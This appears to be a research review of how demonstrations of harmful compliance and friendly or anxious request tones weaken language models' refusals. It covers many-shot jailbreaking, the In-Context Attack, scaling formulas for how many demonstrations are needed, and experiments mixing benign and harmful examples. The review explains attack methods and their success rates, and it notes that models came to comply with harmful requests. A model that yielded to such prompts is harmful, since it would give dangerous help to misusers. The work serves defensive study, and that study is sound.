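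Requests in friendly or emotional tones generally drew more unsafe answers than hostile ones. On HarmBench, curious, fearful and compassionate requests drew unsafe answers 12% to 14% of the time, compared with only 2% to 4% for angry, passive-aggressive, scolding and threatening ones. Emotion alone wasn't enough, since desperate pleading reached only 4.7%. The order was similar on MultiJail, but on JailbreakHub all eleven tones were within about three percentage points of each other.

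Panda and Rai suggest that models learn to associate politeness, curiosity and vulnerability with people who deserve help, whereas safety training focuses on openly harmful content in neutral wording. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A gentle or anxious rewrite may also change the request's apparent purpose, for example by making the person sound worried about a danger rather than interested in causing it. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to preserve the meaning, but they don't report separately checking that it did.

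A more serious problem is that the paper's two measures of the effect can't both be ordinary averages over the same answers. No single tone had a success rate above 13.8% on HarmBench, yet the rates for rewritten requests on that collection average about 36% across the 16 models. Most likely, the higher figures count a request as a success if any of its eleven rewrites worked. The paper doesn't state this, but it interprets the rises as showing that "at least one linguistic style" gets past a model's safeguards.

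If so, the comparison gives the original request one chance to succeed and the rewritten request eleven. Even if tone had no effect, eleven independent attempts with a 7% chance each would produce at least one success about 55% of the time. Rewrites of the same request aren't independent, so this figure overstates the effect of the extra attempts, but the rise from 7.0% to 64.5% can't all be credited to tone.

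On HarmBench, the original requests succeeded about 10% of the time on average. The three most effective tones raised that rate by only two to four percentage points, and the hostile tones lowered it. Even this comparison is uncertain. On JailbreakHub, the original requests succeeded about 32% of the time on average and each of the tones 13% or less, which would mean that every tone, including the friendly ones, cut the rate by more than half. The figures for the original requests and for the tones may use different denominators. The order of the tones is more reliable than the size of any increase, because the study counted all eleven in the same way.

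Rewriting the requests in a neutral tone brought the rates down again, which is some further evidence that wording matters. All the tests used single messages. Neither Panda and Rai nor Xiao and colleagues tested a model released in 2026.

### The missing experiment on sample answers

Both studies changed the request or the training data and put no sample answers in the prompt, so they didn't test how a demonstration's tone affects refusals. No published experiment appears to have varied only the tone of demonstrations and measured how often a safety-trained model refuses.

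The study closest to this question, *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025), tested which features of a sample answer make an untuned base model behave more like an assistant. The model answered each test question with and without a sample answer in the prompt, and a judge model scored both replies for safety and five other qualities. The difference between the two replies' scores measured the sample answer's effect.

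Twenty demonstrations, each a sample question and answer, came from a collection of ordinary chats, and twenty came from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse. GPT-4o rewrote the answers in several styles and left the questions unchanged. The average changes in the safety score were as follows.

| Style of the sample answer | Ordinary chats | Refusal-test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.08 | +1.93 |
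| Introduction, steps and summary | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Longer | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Human-like tone | +0.15 | +0.29 |
| All three combined | +0.14 | +0.31 |
| Refusal followed by useful advice | not applicable | +2.19 |

In ordinary chats about harmless subjects, warmer or longer answers didn't make the model less safe. If anything, the warm tone made it very slightly safer.

In the other column, rewriting the answers to harmful questions in a more human tone seems to remove most of their benefit. But GPT-4o may have removed the refusals while rewriting the answers, in which case the fall is weak evidence about tone. Consistent with this, a set of three demonstrations in the combined style raised the safety score by 1.96 when one of them came from the refusal-test questions, but by only 0.60 when all three were ordinary chats. The combined style evidently didn't prevent a well-chosen safety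 example from working. Hua and colleagues had searched for the best sets, so their search may have favoured examples in which the refusal had survived.

In one of the ordinary chats, a user asks how to opt out of cookies on a particular website. The answer first explains that the assistant can't look this up, then gives general advice. That single harmless sample raised the safety score by 0.59. The example of declining something seems to have helped, and declining is part of what the answer does rather than its tone.

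As in the URIAL tests, the models had no trained refusals for the samples to weaken, and the experiment measured average safety scores rather than refusals. The result is a reason to doubt that the tone of harmless samples matters much, but a safety-trained model could react differently.

Experiments on safety-trained models have so far varied things other than tone. Dai and Patel came close to testing it by using fixed strings in their sample answers, but such strings are format, not tone. They also kept length roughly steady by cutting each demonstration to 2,000 characters. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports no successes in 50 attempts when the prompt contained three harmless samples and no harmful ones. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the comparison varied the number of harmful samples, not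 their tone.

Other research on the style of examples measures different outcomes. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) shows that changing the surface of correct demonstrations can lead a model to wrong predictions. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (2024) found that restyled samples made base models' answers clearer and deeper. Neither paper compares refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varies the tone of refusals, using 15 phrasings that range from formal to empathetic, but in training data rather than in prompts. Models trained on the varied phrasings complied with more harmless requests that sounded harmful than models trained on one stock phrase did. Training on the explanation alone, without the refusal statement, reduced such over-refusal further.

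Some of the effect of style in requests could plausibly carry over to demonstrations. A sample answer in list form and an instruction to create a list both indicate what the reply should look like. The training pairs that Xiao and colleagues used also have the same form as demonstrations of a model complying with harmless requests. If fine-tuning on such pairs can teach a model to associate a style with compliance, a long enough prompt of these demonstrations might do something similar.

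Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the experiments used at least 1,000 examples. The tone of a request can also suggest something about the person asking and what they want, whereas the tone of a sample answer shows only how the assistant talks.

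## How does the effect grow with the number of harmful demonstrations?

Sample answers weaken refusals most clearly when they comply with harmful requests. A model that refuses after one such demonstration may comply after ten or a few hundred. Researchers have measured how this effect grows with the number of demonstrations and fitted a formula to it, although mostly on models from 2023 and 2024.

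### From one demonstration to twenty

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. They reasoned that if a model can learn a task from a few examples, it might learn to comply with harmful requests in the same way. Their In-Context Attack put up to twenty demonstrations of such compliance before a harmful test request. The demonstrations could be on a quite different topic from the test request, so the same set could be used for every request and every model.

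The team tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, plus OpenAI's GPT-4. The test requests came from AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests. The team checked each reply with a search for refusal phrases and a fine-tuned classifier, and a person decided when the two disagreed. The table gives the attack success rates from a 2024 revision of the paper, averaged over three runs.

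| Harmful demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | did not fit | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | did not fit | did not fit | did not fit | 81% |

The table has gaps because the three small models could take in at most 4,096 tokens at once. This limit, called the context window, left no room for twenty demonstrations.

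GPT-4 appeared almost unaffected by five harmful demonstrations, but with fifteen it answered nearly four in five harmful requests. Testing it with no more than five would have led to the wrong conclusion.

The attack was less effective on a second collection, HarmBench. Twenty demonstrations raised GPT-4's rate there from 11% to 65%, and fifteen raised Vicuna's from 19% to 62%. The demonstrations came from AdvBench, so they may have resembled its test requests more closely, which could explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues also gave Vicuna-7B twenty demonstrations of harmful compliance and found a rise of between zero and twenty percentage points, depending on the judge. The size of the effect on any one model is therefore less certain than its direction.

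### From five to 256

At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. About a year later, some models could take in a million tokens or more, as Anil and colleagues noted. The team used the extra room to test prompts with up to 256 demonstrations.

The experiments mainly used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. The harmful requests covered violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and regulated content such as drugs and gambling. Five demonstrations didn't work at all on these requests, but 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompt length tested, about 70,000 tokens.

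To compare models from different developers, Anil and colleagues used a different test, with yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the undesirable answers. A one-word answer is much easier to shift than a page of instructions, so this is weaker evidence about serious misuse than the other results for Claude 2.0. Part of the team also repeated the attack on HarmBench with separate code and got consistent results, though again only on Claude 2.0.

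Demonstrations on a wide range of other topics worked about as well as those on the topic of the final request, so a topic filter is not enough.

### The fitted law

To follow the growth even where sampled replies would show nothing, Anil and colleagues tracked the negative log-likelihood of fixed harmful answers, which falls as those answers become likelier. On all the harmful tasks they considered, it followed this formula, where *n* is the number of demonstrations:

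average negative log-likelihood = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

*C* sets the starting height. With one demonstration, *n*^(−*α*) equals 1, so the value is simply *C* + *K*.

The exponent *α* sets how fast the value falls as the number of demonstrations grows. Because *n* is raised to a power, each doubling of the number of demonstrations shrinks the first term by the same factor. Going from 100 to 200 demonstrations therefore shrinks it by the same proportion as going from one to two.

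*K* is a floor. However many demonstrations the prompt contains, the value never falls below it.

If *K* is zero, taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log(negative log-likelihood) = log *C* − *α* · log *n*

This is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. Its intercept, log *C*, shows how unlikely a harmful answer is at the start, and its slope, −*α*, shows how fast further demonstrations change that. A positive *K* makes the line flatten towards the right.

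This example uses invented numbers to show the roles of *C* and *α*. Suppose that *K* = 0, *C* = 10 and *α* = 0.5, so the negative log-likelihood is 10 divided by the square root of *n*. A negative log-likelihood of *x* corresponds to a probability of e^(−*x*). The first column of results below uses these settings, and the other two change one setting each.

| Demonstrations | *C* = 10, *α* = 0.5 | *C* = 20, *α* = 0.5 | *C* = 10, *α* = 0 |
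|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (0.005%) | 20 (0.0000002%) | 10 (0.005%) |
| 16 | 2.5 (8%) | 5 (0.7%) | 10 (0.005%) |
| 256 | 0.625 (54%) | 1.25 (29%) | 10 (0.005%) |
| 1,024 | 0.31 (73%) | 0.625 (54%) | 10 (0.005%) |

In the first case, the probability of a harmful answer starts at about one in 22,000, reaches only about 1% at five demonstrations, and exceeds 50% by 256. Someone who tests only at five and 256 could therefore mistake a smooth curve for a sudden collapse. The results for Claude 2.0 can be explained without a threshold at which safety training breaks.

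The second case doubles *C*, as a developer might do by making refusals much firmer. With one demonstration, the chance of a harmful answer falls from one in 22,000 to about one in 500 million. But the attacker can get it back to 54% by using four times as many demonstrations, 1,024 instead of 256. In general, doubling *C* multiplies the required number of demonstrations by 2^(1/*α*), so the same change helps more when *α* is small.

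If *α* were 0, the probability would be the same after a thousand demonstrations as after one. Even a partial reduction in *α* would help a great deal. If *α* fell from 0.5 to 0.25 and *C* stayed at 10, the attacker would need 65,536 demonstrations to reach 54%, instead of 256. Raising the floor *K* to 3 would also help, because the probability could then never exceed e^(−3), or about 5%.

This is why Anil and colleagues judge a defence by how it changes the curve as well as by the success rate at one prompt length. They conclude that an effective fix must either flatten the slope or raise *K*. A tester can also use the law to estimate roughly how long a prompt must be to succeed, by measuring a few short prompts and extending the line.

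Real probabilities are harder to interpret than those in the example. Averaging logarithms gives a typical probability across requests, but some requests may be far more vulnerable than the average. The measure also covers only one exact wording of each answer, so small improbabilities add up over a long text. In several of the tests with written-out answers, the values stay above 100. For long answers, how the values change as demonstrations are added is therefore more informative than how large they are.

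### Why a clean fix is hard

Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to a harmful pattern. To check, they gave Claude 2.0 growing numbers of demonstrations for harmless tasks, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense questions. The negative log-likelihood of the target answers followed the same kind of power law. They also built a simplified mathematical model of how a network might find and copy patterns from earlier in its input, and it produced similar curves. They did not test whether real models use that mechanism, leaving that to future work.

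If the same mechanism does produce both effects, a model with *α* close to zero on every task would resist the attack but would also stop benefiting from useful examples. A developer therefore needs *α* to be close to zero for harmful patterns and large for harmless ones.

However, two curves of the same shape don't prove a common mechanism. Even if the mechanism is shared, a model might learn to treat demonstrations of harmful compliance differently from other demonstrations. Anil and colleagues leave that possibility open, though their training experiments mostly raised the intercept without changing the slope. The simplest complete remedy would be a short context window, but that would also prevent people from using the model on long documents.

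The team ran the attack on several sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and fitted the law to each one. Larger models tended to have a larger *α*, so they learned faster from the prompt and needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. In the invented example, raising *α* from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the number of demonstrations needed for a 54% probability from 256 to about 102.

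Large models are useful partly because they learn quickly from examples, so developers are unlikely to give up that ability. But the finding comes from one family of models, and it doesn't mean that a large model is always easier to jailbreak than a small one. With five demonstrations in Wei and colleagues' test, GPT-4 still refused nearly all the harmful requests, while Vicuna-7B and Qwen-7B answered more than 40% of them. Models from different developers differ in safety training as well as size, so a large model can start from a much higher intercept.

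### Does another formula fit just as well?

The power law describes the measurements but does not explain them. A competing account uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. On this account, the model starts by assigning probabilities to the kinds of conversation it could be continuing. Safety training makes conversations in which the assistant refuses harmful requests much more probable than those in which it complies, and each demonstration of harmful compliance is evidence for the second kind.

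In its simplest form, the odds of the harmful pattern after *n* demonstrations are

starting odds × *r*^*n*

where *r* is how many times more probable each demonstration is under the harmful pattern than under the safe one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the starting odds are 1 to 10,000 and *r* is 3. After five demonstrations, the probability of the harmful pattern is about 2%. After ten, it is about 86%.

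Wei and colleagues built their theory on this idea. They treated a model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe text generator, in which the harmful one has a small weight *λ*. They then proved that *k* demonstrations are enough to bring the model's expected harmfulness within *ε* of the harmful generator's if

*k* ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/*λ*) + ln(1/*ε*)) / *Δ*

Here *Δ* is the minimum amount, on a log scale, by which one demonstration distinguishes the two generators. The proof assumes that each generator ignores the earlier conversation, so demonstrations only change the relative weight of the two. Real models are more complicated, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why a few demonstrations might be enough than for calculating how many are needed.

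In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) turned the Bayesian account into a formula that is a viable alternative to the power law. Its parameters represent the starting weight of each pattern, the probability of the examples under each pattern, and how efficiently the model learns from each example. They fitted it to seven fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice reasoning, personality questions and a many-shot jailbreaking set based on HarmBench.

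They compared how well the Bayesian formula, the power law and two other formulas fit the data. The average errors, scaled to be comparable across tasks, ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The Bayesian formula forecast better, at least on small models that the team trained on artificial data. When they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula's error was 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law.

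The two formulas give a defender different predictions about how much firmer refusals help. Suppose safety training makes a harmful answer ten times less likely at the start. In the Bayesian example, the attacker needs about two more demonstrations, because two more factors of 3 nearly cancel the factor of ten. In the power-law example, *C* rises from 10 to 12.3, and the number of demonstrations needed for 54% rises from 256 to about 387. Under the Bayesian formula, the training adds a fixed number of demonstrations, however many the attacker needed before, while under the power law it multiplies that number. If both formulas fit the available data about equally well, a forecast far beyond the tested lengths depends heavily on which one the forecaster chose.

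The formulas all imply that lowering the starting probability of unsafe behaviour is not enough to prevent it. Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. In their fits, tuning had lowered this probability, but enough demonstrations still overcame it. They interpret this to mean that tuning changed how probable each behaviour is at the start but left intact what the model had learned about the unsafe behaviour. They don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian, since formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

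The effect doesn't always grow smoothly. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks* (2025) covers prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and identifies three phases: an early weak point, a stretch in which attacks succeed less often, and a rebound in their success. All three were prominent with two of the kinds of instruction tested, while a third kind mainly showed the rebound. The dip may occur because models make poorer use of very long prompts. Arora and colleagues excluded the last 10% of the context window from their analysis because many models deteriorated near the end. A model that resists attacks at one prompt length may therefore still fail at a longer or shorter one.

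### Reasoning models and current systems

Claude 2.0 and GPT-4 answered straight away. Many newer models first write out a chain of reasoning, which gives them a chance to notice that a prompt is meant to steer them. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this helps. They gave many-shot prompts to two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied how much the models reasoned. OpenAI had not trained either model to resist this attack.

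The clearest results come from arithmetic. The researchers told the model to ignore everything inside a marked part of the prompt, then filled that part with demonstrations of wrong answers. In one version every answer was 42, in another the correct answer plus one, and in a third the correct answer times seven. Longer attacks succeeded more often, as in the earlier studies, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

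In the times-seven version, a little extra reasoning at first made the attack more successful. The researchers believe the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern and more to reject it.

The arithmetic test is easy to score because the model either answers 42 or it doesn't. But the model only had to obey an instruction in its prompt, so the test doesn't involve a trained refusal. To test refusals, the researchers used harmful questions from StrongREJECT, where the many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. The rate reached 25% on a reworded version of the same questions, and more reasoning didn't appear to reduce it. After reading some of the replies, the researchers decided that the reworded task was ambiguous, because it was often unclear whether an answer broke the rules. Some of the answers counted as successful attacks may therefore be acceptable.

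These results are much better than Claude 2.0's, but the two studies used different requests, prompts and judges, and the models had different safety training. Only the arithmetic experiment isolates the effect of reasoning, because it varied the amount of reasoning within the same model. When the models reasoned little, 64 demonstrations were enough to compromise both, and the team found that an attacker could get o1-mini in particular to reason less.

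It is unclear how well models released in 2026 resist many-shot prompts. No many-shot figure for them seems to be readily available, although a developer's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, may contain one. General jailbreak scores are a poor substitute. For example, the jailbreak section of Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 uses StrongREJECT, a benchmark that combines many kinds of attack, so a model can score well overall and still be weak against one of them.

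Resistance also varies with the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The speaker attributes the gap to developers investing in protection against selected kinds of misuse. A model that resists many-shot prompts about weapons could therefore still be easy to turn towards fraud or harassment.

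In April 2024, Anil and colleagues reported that Anthropic had put some mitigations for many-shot jailbreaking in place, including changes to the prompt before it reaches the model. Researchers were still working on the problem in May 2026, when *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* appeared.

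## What does a model infer from demonstrations of compliance?

A demonstration of harmful compliance shows an assistant both being helpful and breaking a rule, and a model could learn either pattern. If it learns general helpfulness, a prompt full of friendly answers about harmless topics, such as cactuses and tablecloths, might also make it more willing to answer harmful requests. If it learns to break the rule, harmless samples shouldn't have that effect. Developers need to know which pattern the model learns because few-shot prompts in ordinary products consist mostly of helpful answers to harmless questions.

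Dai and Patel tested this by mixing benign and harmful compliance demonstrations in one prompt and varying the number of each. They used four open models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-4-31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and OLMo-3.1-32B. They placed each mixture before the same 1,404 harmful test requests.

### Three hypotheses about what counts

Under the total-count hypothesis, a model learns from demonstrations that the assistant complies with any request. If so, a prompt with twelve benign demonstrations and four harmful ones should weaken refusals as much as a prompt with sixteen harmful ones.

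Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only the harmful demonstrations should have an effect, because the model already answers harmless requests and another example of that adds no information.

Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds of demonstration affect compliance, but not equally. Benign demonstrations might raise compliance with harmful requests, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it, which they call dilution.

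The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, with the harmless ones first and the harmful ones directly before the test request. The harmless questions came from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. The same model wrote all the sample answers, so the harmless and harmful ones probably differed little in style.

For the first test, the researchers fixed the total number of demonstrations at six values from 4 to 128 and raised the share that were harmful from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. If only the total mattered, the compliance rate would stay flat. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, it generally rose with the harmful share, and a chi-squared test rejected a flat line at every total. In GPT-OSS, the rate hardly changed. The chi-squared test rejected a flat line at four of the six totals, but at none when the researchers used a different set of benign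 questions. The conclusion that all four models distinguish harmful from benign demonstrations is therefore weaker for GPT-OSS.

The second test separates the other two hypotheses. The researchers kept the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of benign ones, and fitted this equation to the replies:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · log(*N*ₕ + 1) + *β*₂ · log(*N*ᵦ + 1)

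*P* is the probability that the model complies with a harmful request, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of compliance. *N*ₕ and *N*ᵦ are the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations. A *β*₂ of zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution.

Because the counts enter as logarithms, *β*₂ describes the effect of doubling *N*ᵦ + 1, not of adding one demonstration. Each doubling multiplies the odds by 2 to the power *β*₂. The last column of the table gives the calculated effect of 31 benign demonstrations, which is five doublings (from 1 to 32).

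| Model | Compliance rate with no demonstrations | *β*₂ | Odds of compliance after adding 31 benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 times as high |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 times as high |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 times as high |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 times as high |

If harmful demonstrations had brought Gemma's compliance rate to 50%, adding 31 harmless exchanges would lower it to about 33%. In GPT-OSS, the same addition would raise a rate of 10% to about 11%. This increase has little practical importance, but with roughly 42,000 replies in the regression, even an effect this small can be statistically significant (*p* = 0.011).

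There is almost no evidence from these finished models that demonstrating helpfulness alone weakens refusals. In two of them, harmless demonstrations about ordinary subjects strengthened refusals.

### Do harmless samples push towards refusal?

One result for Llama suggests that benign demonstrations do more than cancel the effect of harmful ones. After 48 benign and 16 harmful demonstrations, Llama complied about 23% of the time, 10.5 percentage points less than its rate of about 34% with no demonstrations. Cancellation alone could have brought compliance back down to 34%, but not below it.

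Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant, and that this character includes refusing harmful requests. This explanation fits the result, but they didn't look inside the models. Any long conversation may also make Llama refuse more often, whatever the conversation contains. Testing a prompt with an equally long stretch of neutral text would help rule that out.

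The researchers also repeated the first test with two other sets of benign questions. One came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. For the other, a model rewrote harmful requests to be harmless but kept their general sentence structure, producing questions such as one about building a PC. Compliance in Llama, Gemma and OLMo again rose with the share of harmful demonstrations. The rewritten questions resembled the harmful ones in wording, and the researchers had also made the demonstrations more similar in length, so the models were evidently responding to whether the request was harmful and not just to how it sounded.

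This check supports rejecting the total-count hypothesis but is less informative about dilution. When the total is fixed, each added harmful demonstration replaces a benign one, so either change could have caused the higher compliance rate.

### Before and after preference optimization

OLMo's training stages are published, so researchers could see when benign demonstrations stop affecting compliance with harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning, *β*₂ was +0.092, which means that 31 benign demonstrations would multiply the odds of compliance by about 1.4. After direct preference optimization (DPO), the coefficient was −0.011 and no longer significant. It stayed near zero after the final stage of reinforcement learning, which lowered the overall compliance rate.

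The early version therefore behaved as the worry about helpfulness predicts. Dai and Patel describe its safety responses as entangled with general cooperativeness. A model that has only imitated good replies may have learned to loosely associate smooth conversations with helpful answers. Preference pairs compare two replies to the same request, which could teach a sharper distinction between requests to answer and requests to refuse. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

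It also doesn't show whether the method or the training data made the difference, since both changed between the two stages. It covers only one model, because most developers don't release their intermediate versions, and it doesn't explain why Llama and Gemma went further than OLMo and showed dilution. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a model by imitation alone has some reason to check whether harmless examples weaken its refusals.

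### Nearby demonstrations have more influence

Under all three hypotheses, only the number of demonstrations of each kind matters, so their order should not affect compliance. Dai and Patel put the same 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations in five different orders. The compliance rate varied by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, but again hardly changed in GPT-OSS.

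Harmful demonstrations had the most influence when they were close to the test request. When they were further away, it made almost no difference whether they were at the beginning or in the middle of the conversation. The models seem to give extra weight to recent exchanges. The pattern was less regular when the prompt had unequal numbers of the two kinds of demonstrations, but recent ones still generally had more influence.

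Because of recency, the regression's coefficients may not hold for other arrangements of the prompt, since the harmful demonstrations always came right before the test request. But this order makes the dilution result more convincing, because the benign demonstrations came first and adding more of them didn't move the harmful ones away from the request.

### Copying the opening of an answer without complying

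People who worry about the tone of sample answers often expect the model to copy a warm, obliging tone and then comply because it has adopted that tone. The fixed strings that Dai and Patel put before their sample answers come close to testing this. One was the neutral label "Answer:" and the other was a cheerful offer to help.

After a prompt with 64 demonstrations, half of them harmful, Llama copied the neutral opening in 86.9% of its refusals. It copied the cheerful one in 51.5%, offering to help and then declining. Llama could evidently copy the cheerful opening without going on to comply.

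Gemma, by contrast, used the cheerful opening in 52.1% of the answers in which it complied, but in only 0.1% of its refusals. When it refuses, it seems to drop the format of the samples and use its own. GPT-OSS also rarely copied an opening, because it usually gave a standard refusal. OLMo was between Llama and Gemma, and copied some openings in both compliant answers and refusals.

Changing the mix of demonstrations affected Llama's compliance more than its copying of the neutral opening. As the harmful share rose from a quarter to three quarters, Llama's rate of copying the opening stayed between 86% and 92%. Over the same range, in runs without any added opening, its compliance rose from 10.5 percentage points below its rate with no demonstrations to 17 points above it. A defender who tracked only how often Llama copied the opening would have missed the change in its refusals.

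In every model, copied openings were more common in compliant answers than in refusals. This doesn't show that the copying caused the compliance. In Gemma, for example, a refusal may replace everything the model would otherwise have imitated.

The effect of the cheerful opening on compliance varied by model. Compared with samples that had no added opening, the compliance rate rose in Llama and OLMo, didn't change in GPT-OSS, and fell by 19 to 23 percentage points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted the format it normally uses when it complies.

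Even this experiment doesn't isolate tone. An offer to help signals compliance as well as friendliness, and the comparison was with no opening, so some of the effect might come from having any fixed phrase there. The results are still hard to reconcile with a general rule that a friendly manner leads to compliance, because that rule didn't hold in Llama's refusals or in Gemma.

### Demonstrations as evidence

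In the Bayesian account, each demonstration multiplies the odds that the assistant is a compliant one. This account extends easily to mixed prompts if benign demonstrations have their own factor.

Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and each harmful demonstration multiplies them by 3. After six demonstrations, the odds are 729 to 1,000, or a probability of 42%. A seventh raises them to 2,187 to 1,000, or 69%. Now add ten benign demonstrations, each weak evidence for a normal assistant that multiplies the odds by 0.9. Together they multiply the odds by 0.9^10, or about 0.35, which lowers the probability to 43% and cancels almost all the effect of one harmful demonstration.

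The three hypotheses now differ only in the factor for a benign demonstration. If it is 3, only the total number of demonstrations matters. If it is 1, only the number of harmful demonstrations matters. A factor between 1 and 3 gives amplification, and a factor below 1 gives dilution.

A factor below 1 is harder to explain. The theory of Wei and colleagues assumes that its safe and harmful text generators assign the same probabilities to requests, so only the answers can distinguish them. But a safe assistant and a harmful one would both explain how to water a cactus, so a benign demonstration should have a factor close to 1. OLMo fits that prediction, while Llama and Gemma don't.

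The theory can accommodate them only if the requests themselves count as evidence. This is plausible, because conversations in which people ask about recipes and homework are typical of an assistant with ordinary limits and may be less typical of one that answers anything. But the theory would then need a different assumption about requests, and its proof covers only the original one.

Another problem with the simple account is that it predicts no recency effect, because multiplying the same factors gives the same product in any order.

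The other is the shape of the growth, since the simple Bayesian model doesn't yield the power law that Anil and colleagues measured. The table compares the negative log-likelihoods given by the invented odds above with those of a power law that starts at the same value, has no floor and halves with each fourfold increase in demonstrations. It treats the probability that the assistant complies as the probability of the harmful answer.

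| Harmful demonstrations | Power law | Simple Bayesian model | Bayesian model with discounted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.81 | 5.81 | 5.81 |
| 4 | 2.91 | 2.59 | 4.72 |
| 16 | 1.45 | 0.00002 | 2.59 |
| 64 | 0.73 | practically 0 | 0.14 |
| 256 | 0.36 | practically 0 | 0.00002 |

In the simple model, the value roughly halves between one and four demonstrations, then shrinks more than 100,000-fold between four and sixteen. On a log-log plot, the curve bends sharply downward instead of following a straight line.

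Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tried to reconcile the two by discounting the evidence. In their model, *N* demonstrations count as only *N*^(1 − *α*) pieces of evidence, where *α* is between 0 and 1:

log odds = *b* + *γ* · *N*^(1 − *α*)

Here *b* is the logarithm of the starting odds and *γ* is the strength of the evidence. If *α* is 0.5, 64 demonstrations count as eight. In the invented case, the odds then rise above even at the fortieth demonstration instead of the seventh. The last column of the table uses an *α* of 0.5.

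The discount is an assumption, however. Bigelow and colleagues note that under Bayes' theorem alone, the evidence from equally informative examples should grow in proportion to their number. They took the power law from earlier measurements and derived a discount that would slow the growth to match it, so their model can't explain where the power law comes from.

It doesn't fully reproduce the law either, because it delays the abrupt change without removing it. The discounted column reaches the same values as the simple one, but at 16 demonstrations instead of 4 and 256 instead of 16. Over a short range, the curves can look similar, which may be why Arora and colleagues found that their Bayesian formula and the power law fitted real data about equally well.

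The discounted model predicts behaviour accurately across the range that Bigelow and colleagues tested. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 demonstrations of yes-or-no answers that fitted a particular character, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The discounted model's predictions for conditions that weren't used to fit it correlated at 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities, and the results were similar for two other language models of about the same size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama also followed the formula, but it took on the character after only a few examples.

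The same experiments included activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. Steering moved the learning curve left or right, as a change in the starting odds would. Near the crossover, a small change in either the steering or the number of examples could shift Llama's answers abruptly, although the log odds changed smoothly.

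This supports the separation between where a model starts and how fast it learns from its prompt. But answering a yes-or-no question about personality is very different from refusing a request, and an S-shaped curve with several adjustable settings can fit many patterns. High correlations between probabilities also reveal little about accuracy at the extremes, where 99% and 99.99% are almost the same probability but differ a hundredfold in negative log-likelihood. The discount depends only on the number of examples, not their order, so the mathematical model doesn't explain the recency effect.

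### Heads that copy earlier answers

The Bayesian account describes a model's behaviour but doesn't specify the mechanism behind it. The best-known candidate is the induction head. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information forward from earlier tokens, and an induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Okonkwo" appears in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head makes "Okonkwo" more likely to come next.

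*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads that does this. The first head adds to each token information about the token before it, so "Okonkwo" is marked as following "Mrs". When the model reaches the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer finds the token marked this way and raises the probability that "Okonkwo" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training.

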